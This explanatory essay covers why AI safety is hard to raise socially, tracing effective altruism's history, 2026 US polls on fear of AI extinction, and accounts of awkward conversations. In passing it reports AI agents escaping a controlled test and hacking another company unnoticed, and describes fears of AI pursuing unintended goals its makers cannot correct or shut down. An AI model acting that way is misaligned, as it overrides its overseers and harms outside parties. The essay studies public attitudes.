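# Why AI safety is hard to raise in ordinary company, and how communities shape which causes people take up

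## AI safety as a cause, and how its reputation has changed

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. It is both a research field and a cause, meaning a problem that people consider worth donating to, volunteering for or building a career around. Many people who worry about these harms find them awkward to mention at dinner or at work, and find it even harder to present AI safety as something to give money to, as one might give to a hospice. In a few communities, social pressure instead encourages people to work on AI safety, and doing so brings them friends, status and a salary.

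Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and cannot reliably tell what a system will pursue in situations that training did not cover. AI safety researchers fear that if a system plans better than people do and pursues goals its makers did not intend, its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the AI field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans, and that nobody knows how to do that safely. Extinction is the extreme case of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others in AI safety worry about people using AI to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

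The daily work of AI safety is mostly technical. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field as a branch of philanthropy, describes research on robustness (whether a system works reliably in unfamiliar conditions) and interpretability (what goes on inside it), alongside campaigns for independent audits and export controls. It distinguishes this community from AI ethics, whose members concentrate on bias, transparency and inequality, though both groups worry about manipulation, privacy and lost jobs.

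### Effective altruism and the rationalists

Much of the field developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. EA grew out of an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that a passer-by should save a drowning child even if it means ruining good clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also make sacrifices for children abroad. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the practical side came later. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away at least a tenth of their income.

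This leads to AI only when someone asks which problem deserves the next hour or dollar, which effective altruists call cause prioritisation. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, and a longtermist, who also gives weight to people not yet born, gets a far larger number. The one-in-a-million estimate is the weak point because extinction happens at most once. As Campos and Schiff point out, funders therefore have few or no past cases to learn from, whereas an environmental group can count species or test a river. *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an *Economist* editorial that ran under that title in Hindustan Times, also objects that extinction is so dire that in crude calculations even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people now alive.

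The worry about AI is older than EA. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers only in 2005. An online community of "rationalists" formed around his essays and a shared blog, LessWrong. They like to settle questions by calculation and make a point of accepting inconvenient truths. Their membership and ideas overlap heavily with EA's.

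That origin still shapes how the field looks from outside. When the field began, it had no degree courses or established credentials, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of credibility, and researchers shared much of their work on forums without formal peer review. Critics cited by Campos and Schiff call the result a "near-monoculture". EA also supports other causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development receives much more of the movement's money, even if AI safety now gets the most emphasis.

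### Norms, legitimate causes and social gradients

Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, a group's shared sense of what its members do, and injunctive norms, its shared sense of what they approve of. Suppose a colleague passes a sponsorship form for a charity run round the office. If nearly everyone signs for ten pounds, signing is the descriptive norm. If colleagues also think well of anyone who signs, and badly of anyone who asks whether the charity is any good, they hold an injunctive norm too. The two can differ. When money is short, most of the office may pass the form along unsigned and still approve of giving.

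A cause is legitimate when a community accepts it without asking for a justification, so legitimacy depends on the community as well as on the cause. An office worker who asks colleagues to sponsor a run for cancer research does not have to explain why cancer matters. If the run were for research on controlling superintelligent AI, colleagues would probably ask some questions, and perhaps make a joke, before sponsoring it. Effective altruists would need little explanation.

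A social gradient is the direction in which a community's rewards (approval, status, friends, jobs, money) push its members' choices. Public-health researchers use the phrase differently, for differences in health between social classes. A gradient makes some choices easier than others but does not determine them, and people who follow it can still sincerely believe in the cause they take up.

### From mailing lists to the front page

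Through the 2000s and early 2010s, fear of AI was a fringe concern. A small group of private donors funded the work. Much of the discussion was on mailing lists used by transhumanists, who look forward to a "post-human" future, and only a minority of the people at the leading institutes had a background in technical AI research. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* reached a wider readership in 2014, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the same risks. Even sympathetic people had doubts. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an effective altruism (EA) conference in 2026, told AFP that he had at first found the movement's turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" but now thinks he was wrong.

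ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made AI a subject of ordinary talk. In the spring of 2023, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and fellow winner Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google over the risks. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The organisers wrote in the preamble that such concerns can be "difficult to voice", and they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared them.

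People in the movement cited the statement to give their concerns credibility. One commenter on a forum post about it, *Statement on AI Extinction*, credited it with bringing extinction risk into the Overton window, the range of opinions the public treats as respectable, and reported showing a slide about it in almost every talk to charities, business leaders or officials. Outsiders were less sure, and in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, a natural suspicion when several signatories were selling the technology.

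In 2025 a stronger form of the argument reached general readers. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book whose title states its thesis. In October the Future of Life Institute released an open letter that went beyond the 2023 signatories' request for attention. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, neither of whom is associated with the rationalist community.

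The following summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Neither company had noticed at first. On 8 September, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly. His post, which accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay supporting a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI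 also backed the idea.

By then the subject had reached people with no tie to the field. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, a mother who was scrolling through the warnings on her way home from the school drop-off when she stopped in her tracks. The debate was still hard to join. In *A normie’s guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*, Jaipragas (2026) complained on behalf of ordinary citizens about the amount of jargon, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

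Attention also brought political enemies. In mid-September, the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the attacks as an attempt to discredit broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult". Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, responded that the movement had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. When someone raises AI risk in company, listeners may now be less likely to hear it as science fiction and more likely to hear it as a sign of political allegiance.

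AI safety stayed in the news in the last months of 2026. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that money from the cause had entered campaign finance. After the midterm elections of 3 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that one political committee favouring AI regulation had won all six races it spent money on, but they thought it was unclear how much AI had affected the results for Congress. Also in November, Meta's AI chief warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted a congresswoman who wanted a pause.

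By then some AI safety advocates were openly criticising Anthropic, the most successful company to come out of their own movement. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on 30 November Amodei delayed the training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. The shares rose by roughly 7 per cent. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* offered advice that week to readers worn out by the news.

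### Believing, talking and acting

When people who work on AI safety say that the cause is hard to motivate, they may mean any of three different problems: others do not believe its claims, do not want to talk about it, or do not act on it.

Some serious thinkers doubt that AI threatens human survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown and sees a greater danger in centralised control of AI, which would govern what people read and hear. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Someone persuaded by these arguments has weighed the claim and rejected it, and has no social barrier to overcome. Belief also comes in degrees. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive the decade, so a listener who says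 "it probably won't happen" may not be disagreeing with him.

People can worry about AI risk and still be reluctant to talk about it. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism (EA), urges readers to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, and says that many keep quiet instead. This is an insider's impression, since the organisation campaigns on the issue and does not estimate how many people keep quiet, but it agrees with what the Center for AI Safety wrote in 2023. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, observed that much of the EA movement was not speaking up while officials attacked it. Olvera also observed that many members, even in AI safety, do not share the view that AI will kill everyone, so silence can reflect doubt as well as worry.

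Some people believe the warnings about AI and talk about them, but do nothing more. The SmarterArticles essay opens with a reader who hears Hubinger's odds, perhaps mentions them to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email. Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone isn't worried, since people also drive cars while worrying about the climate, and one person's abstention changes little. Giving money, changing jobs, visiting a representative, or letting the issue decide a vote are better tests. On voting, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most significant driver of the voter backlash in the midterms.

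What people believe about AI safety can differ from what they say and do about it. A donor may give for years without telling her family, while a guest who brings up p(doom) at every party may never donate. Where working on AI safety earns social approval, a newcomer may take a job in the field before deciding whether he believes AI threatens humanity. A poll on that question measures belief. Researchers have to study conversations to learn when people stay silent, and votes, careers and donations to learn how they act.

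## What people say about AI risk when pollsters ask

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation in September 2026, five polling organisations asked Americans about the dangers of AI. Most respondents said they were worried, including about human survival when the question mentioned it. These results suggest that people outside the field don't find AI risk silly. But the share counted as worried varies by tens of percentage points depending on the wording of the question, and very few people name AI when pollsters ask an open-ended question about the country's biggest problem.

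### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a research firm in London, ran the earliest of the five polls for the news outlet Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), the firm questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk of that, and 26 per cent saw a moderate risk. Politico added the three groups together and reported, in a passage Common Dreams quoted, that 63 per cent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Forty-eight per cent of respondents favoured a pause in developing more advanced models, 31 per cent wanted development to continue, and 22 per cent did not know.

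Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The main results of the other three polls are about harm and control. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of them worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. According to The Straits Times, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI down would be good, while 13 per cent thought it would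 be bad.

AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

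Sampling error in these polls is about three percentage points either way, too little to change the finding that most people are worried. The wording of the questions adds much more uncertainty.

### How the wording moves the figures

Two polls that used a stricter threshold produced much lower numbers. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. They listed several possible consequences of AI and asked how great the risk of each was. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, the lowest figure for any risk on the list. By comparison, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose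 the ability to make their own decisions.

The other poll came before the September news. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

| Poll (2026) | Answer that counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
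| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | A high risk of extinction | 33% |
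| The Argument, May–June | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table comes largely from people who chose a middle option. In Politico's poll that option was "moderate", which could mean a one-in-fifty chance to one respondent and a one-in-three chance to another. News reports tend to drop such distinctions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", but 26 per cent chose that answer and 37 per cent chose a more serious one. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) includes Quinnipiac's "somewhat concerned" respondents in its headline figure.

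People can also be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A homeowner may be very concerned about fire and still expect the house to be standing in thirty years, and a respondent can tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned about what AI "could potentially" do while thinking that it probably won't. Stricter wordings undercount concern. The Argument's 27 per cent leaves out anyone who, like Hubinger, takes the danger very seriously but doesn't think extinction is likely.

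When pollsters ask people to rate possible catastrophes one by one, respondents can call all of them likely. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine potential causes was to wipe out humanity. Forty-four per cent said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 70 per cent said the same of nuclear weapons, 62 per cent of an act of God, and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. Some of the 44 per cent presumably called all nine likely.

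Far fewer Americans name AI when they have to choose the most likely cause of extinction than when they rate possible causes. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, asked Americans to choose the most likely cause. About 42 per cent named nuclear war and about 4 per cent named AI. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens pick up to three causes, and 55 per cent included nuclear war. The questions differ in more than their format, so the comparison is rough, but nuclear war kept well over half of its support when people had to choose instead of rate, while AI lost nine-tenths. This suggests that in 2023 many Americans were willing to call AI a possible cause of extinction, but hardly any thought it was the main one. Repeating the Rethink Priorities question after September 2026 would show whether that has changed.

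Respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. They may well have been right, since a technology can do both, but people who agree with a worrying statement about AI may also agree with a cheerful one.

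Answers about policy show the same sensitivity. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, and 30 per cent chose to stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Many Americans who accept a pause when it is the only restriction offered evidently prefer a milder one when that is also an option.

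All this is a reason to distrust any single percentage, but it doesn't mean the polls created the worry. More than a quarter of voters expressed it even under the 2026 wording least likely to draw it out, in a poll taken before the summer's hacking incident and the September resignations.

### Change since 2023 and the political divide

Trends in opinion about AI are harder to establish than levels because, as Our World in Data points out, most surveys record a single moment and long-run, comparable data is rare. YouGov has asked several times about concern that AI could end humanity, and its results show a political difference that an overall average would hide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while concern among conservatives as a group was almost unchanged,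 at 45 per cent in 2023 and 44 per cent in 2026.

Concern probably did not rise steadily between those dates. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which 36 per cent were concerned that AI would end the human race. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned (46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans).

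Pessimism about AI also predates the September news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. It found that 42 per cent expected AI to have a bad effect on the United States over the next decade, and 17 per cent expected a good one. In April 2025, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 44 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share was 53 per cent in September 2026, little changed since March. The public had already soured on AI before the warnings and resignations, which may have given some people a graver way to express their dislike. CBS found that respondents who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

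The partisan gap in worry about AI depends on the question. In Politico's poll, which sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 per cent on each side thought it almost certain. The gap was wider in the ABC poll, where 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a "high risk" of extinction. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

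Other researchers found little or no political divide. CBS reported that views did not closely follow partisanship. Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, asked people about sixteen worries about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on their overall concern. Its model, which included demographic traits, explained only 8 per cent of the variation between people.

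It seems plausible that supporters of both parties feel a vague unease about AI but divide when a question touches on something their leaders are fighting over, such as regulation or the speed of development. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", but YouGov's figure for conservatives, 44 per cent, has not fallen. Someone who assumes that a conservative relative will scoff at AI risk has at best slightly better than even odds of being right, because even a relative who isn't worried may not scoff.

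Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the worry either. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37 per cent of those who never used them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI in general, about the same as the public. Age may be part of the reason, since young people tend to use AI more. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that young adults' concern has kept rising, with job losses prominent among their worries.

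### Concern is not salience

Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against other concerns. Asking people "How concerned are you about AI?" brings AI to mind, so their answers cannot measure its salience. Pollsters can measure it with open questions that do not mention AI.

Gallup asks the best-known open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers offer no list, and people may name more than one problem. In July 2026 Gallup (2026) put the question to 1,200 adults by telephone. Twenty-eight per cent named the government or poor leadership, 12 per cent immigration, and 11 per cent the high cost of living. Less than 0.5 per cent gave an answer that Gallup filed under "advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that category at 1 per cent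 in August and September. In the same month that Quinnipiac reported that 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, about 1 per cent volunteered technology as a leading national problem.

Gallup's question has its own bias against AI. The word "today" prompts people to name problems they already have, and extinction is in the future. Gallup also has no separate category for AI, so a respondent who says that AI is taking people's jobs may be counted under unemployment. The environment, pollution and climate change together drew only 1 per cent in July, although many Americans care about them. A score near zero therefore means that an issue is not at the front of people's minds, though they may still think it important.

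The Argument's poll is more telling, because it measured belief and priority in the same people. Six per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-seven per cent thought extinction from AI was likely, but most of them, 25 per cent of all voters, did not rank AI that high. That leaves only about 2 per cent of voters who did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. This difference is small, and because the percentages are rounded, there may be no difference at all.

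Some of the 27 per cent may have given a bleak answer to a bleak question without meaning it, then forgotten about it. Others may have meant it but see no use in voting on the issue. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, which gives them little reason to choose a candidate over it. Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, AI risk could suddenly matter much more to voters after a disaster.

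Several findings fit Jain's explanation. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but only 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before but still far below the share who worry about jobs in general. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *Terminator*, in which the robots "came back and killed everybody". A pollster would record Theusch as worried, but he also said there was nothing he could do to control where AI was going.

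AI also ranks low outside the United States. In 2025 Gallup asked people in 107 countries, "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first, named by a median of 23 per cent of adults. Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026) puts work, including unemployment, second at 10 per cent. Politics and safety were the other common answers, and AI was not among them. The survey predates the events of 2026 and measures only salience. The polls on extinction described above were all of Americans, so they don't show how much people elsewhere would worry if a pollster raised the subject.

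AI may have climbed the American rankings since The Argument's poll in June. 80,000 Hours guesses that it was the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the midterm backlash, which would imply well over 6 per cent, though 80,000 Hours is an organisation that wants AI to matter. Even if the guess is right, much of the effect could come from data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In the ABC poll, 72 per cent opposed a new one in their community. Voters can oppose a data centre because it is noisy and nearby, without having any view about superintelligence.

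### What outsiders dismiss, and what nobody has asked them

These polls contradict the simple claim that outsiders dismiss AI risk. Only about a quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned, and the share would have been higher if most thought the idea absurd. A person who mentions the danger to a stranger in 2026 is probably talking to someone who would admit to some worry, at least to a pollster.

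People who say they worry about AI may not have the same danger in mind as AI safety researchers. When Quinnipiac asked which troubled people more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents. Researchers work on both, but the second is the scenario that first set the field apart, in which a system pursues goals of its own and its makers cannot stop it. A listener who agrees that AI is dangerous may be thinking of hackers or her son's job, and may still find the argument about uncontrollable systems strange.

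Survey responses are also private. People tick a box or talk to a stranger, without friends or family there to react. Their answers don't show how they would respond if a relative brought up extinction at dinner, or what they assume everyone else at the table thinks. The September polls also did not test whether people consider AI safety a suitable cause for charity. Someone can want the government to keep AI under control and still find it odd that a friend gives a tenth of her salary to AI safety.

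No pollster appears to have published a figure for how often people discuss extinction from AI with family or friends. The nearest measure is from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some of them may only have seen a headline, and respondents have some incentive to appear well informed. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how many of them talked about the news.

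## What happens when someone raises AI risk in conversation

There is no survey data on these conversations, so the evidence comes from first-hand accounts. Most were written by people who worry about AI, for forums where others share that worry. The accounts overrepresent conversations that went badly, because people rarely write about uneventful ones. They can't show how often the subject goes badly, but they show where it tends to go wrong. Psychologists have studied some of the same reactions in other settings.

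### An ordinary question

In *A friction in my dealings with friends who have not yet bought*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who speaks publicly about AI risk, says his awkward conversations start when a friend asks what he has been up to lately. In other accounts, a mother asks her son why he wants a PhD, or two strangers on a plane start talking about work. The person asking risks very little and expects a one- or two-sentence answer, and the other person has about a second to decide whether to be vague or frank.

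A technical AI safety researcher has described being deliberately vague about work on a flight to California. The researcher told the woman in the next seat about some work on "AI control", which looks for ways to keep an AI from misbehaving even if its developers don't trust it. This was true but left out that the AI might try to kill everyone and that the problem might have no solution. The researcher wanted a chat, a book and a nap, and saw nothing to gain from a high-stakes conversation even if it convinced her. The researcher mostly avoids the subject in pubs too, unless in the mood for an argument.

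A listener who gets a vague answer doesn't notice what they have missed. The woman on the plane probably came away picturing routine engineering, and missed a chance to ask about a danger that, if real, concerns her too. The researcher conceded that answering vaguely was distorting, and wasn't sure it would be a good rule for everyone.

It is also hard to stay vague with someone who cares about the answer. A computer science student told his mother that he wanted to do a PhD to help others as much as possible. She asked, as any parent might, how a PhD would do that, and he mentioned reducing existential risks. This alarmed her, so he retreated and said that AI with good goals could solve many of the world's problems. She asked what would happen if the goals weren't good, and he admitted that AI could kill off humanity.

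The student then asked other effective altruists how they talk about such work without sounding like members of a doomsday cult. One replied that a direct explanation excites about 20 per cent of people and frightens the other 80 per cent, so it was better to mention research on "safe and fair AI". The percentages were a guess, but the worry about how people will react is common. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, says on its page *Psychology of x-risk* that people may think you are crazy if you bring the subject up.

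Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that hedging causes some of the trouble, because listeners pick up social cues and a speaker who seems ashamed of the belief teaches them to treat it as shameful. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had clearly misjudged the official, but an official who dines with AI safety advocates is not typical, and Soares had a book coming out that took the frank approach.

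### Why the claim sounds absurd

The student's mother said "Whoa", which expresses surprise more than disagreement. People often judge surprising claims before hearing any argument. One way they do this is what Yudkowsky called the absurdity heuristic, which is to consider a claim improbable because it doesn't resemble anything they know. It usually works, as when people doubt that an egg unscrambled itself or that a dead person came back to life.

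Yudkowsky thought the rule fails in three kinds of case. People may know the underlying laws and still trust appearances, like someone who refuses to believe the calculation that a helium balloon will rise. They may ignore good but abstract evidence. Or they may apply the rule to something whose appearance changes greatly over time, such as technology over fifty years. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a later essay that takes up his argument, gives the example of a man who hears about evolution and finds it too absurd to consider further.

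The changing appearance of technology is the most relevant case for AI. A person in 1900 would have found much of the present absurd, so the strangeness of a forecast about 2050 is weak evidence against it. But this argument doesn't show that the forecast is right. Someone defending the claim about the balloon can calculate how fast it will rise, while nobody can make a similar calculation for superintelligence.

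Yudkowsky also claimed that over the last few centuries people would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" than by saying "absurd". Whether he is right depends on how many absurd-sounding predictions come true. Suppose one forecaster gives every such prediction a 1 per cent chance, and another says "I don't know" and gives each of them 50 per cent. A standard scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability he gave to what happened. The dismissive forecaster's penalty is 0.01 when he is right and 4.6 when he is wrong, while the agnostic's is always 0.69. The dismissive forecaster does better unless more than about 15 per cent of the absurd-sounding predictions come true. Some famous ones did come true. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for telling investors that radio would carry the human voice across the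 Atlantic, and he turned out to be right. But famous successes don't show how often such predictions come true, because people have forgotten most of the ones that failed.

A listener who finds an AI takeover absurd therefore has a fair reason to start with a low estimate of its likelihood, but not to ignore later evidence.

Yudkowsky suspected that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when the speaker uses it to ask for something. A man who says he saw a little blue man gets a puzzled look. If he asks for your wallet so that the little blue man can bring you a pot of gold, you take him for a swindler. People who raise AI risk often do want something, such as a donation, a vote or a mother's approval for years of further study, so their listeners have reason to be more careful than they would be with idle speculation.

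Some listeners believe the claim straight away. After a new co-director of New York's effective altruism group told his family about the job, his 93-year-old grandmother looked up the movement online. She then called him about the coming AI apocalypse and asked whether they should have an emergency plan in case robots started taking over. He tells the story as an affectionate joke about newcomers who meet too much material at once, but she responded as a sensible person would to a flood warning, by asking what the family should do. People who believe the claim this readily may be frightened and then find they can do very little about it.

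The claim may also sound less absurd than it used to. In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer who canvassed for politicians friendly to AI safety reports that voters had become willing to talk about existential risk within about six months. This fits the polls of 2026, but canvassers and pollsters are strangers, so voters don't risk a friendship by talking to them.

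### A limited budget of odd opinions

A speaker who seems odd on one subject may lose credibility on others. Wildeford (2014), in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, compared this to spending from a limited budget. He argued that people take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd trait affects how they see the whole person. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will meet resistance on all four. Wildeford advised picking one and being conventional about the rest.

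On this account, the student's mother had to absorb all at once that her son had joined an unfamiliar movement, wanted to do as much good as possible, and thought AI might kill everyone. Any one of these might have worried her less on its own.

Wildeford admitted that his evidence wasn't strong. Social psychologists had already described something similar called idiosyncrasy credit, in which a group tolerates more unusual behaviour from members who have earned its goodwill. *Can you gain weirdness points* notes that psychologists define this credit by the expectations of a particular group, not of society at large. One reader of Wildeford's post had noticed that being efficient and helpful at work let him voice stranger opinions there, but not with other people. Similarly, a family will probably tolerate stranger claims about AI from a sister they have always thought level-headed than from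 a new boyfriend.

Listeners' tolerance for odd opinions isn't fixed, and one odd opinion can even increase it. Another reader observed that a vegan who talks about effective altruism may get a better hearing from other vegans than a meat-eater would, because they already share one unusual belief. How odd an opinion seems can also change. Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry about AI, so a speaker who shares the worry hardly seems odd, though one who builds a career on it probably still does.

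### The long explanation

A listener who isn't put off may ask why an AI would want to kill anyone. People who make bold claims in casual conversation are expected to answer questions about them. The researcher on the plane thought it would be rude to announce that everyone is going to die and then refuse to discuss it, and that people who want others to spend money on their cause have an even greater duty to answer. One frank sentence can therefore commit both people to an hour of argument. The speaker has to give an explanation he may have given many times before, and this repetition eventually wears some advocates out. The listener gives up part of her evening and may lose a debate about a subject that is new to her and that the speaker thinks about all day.

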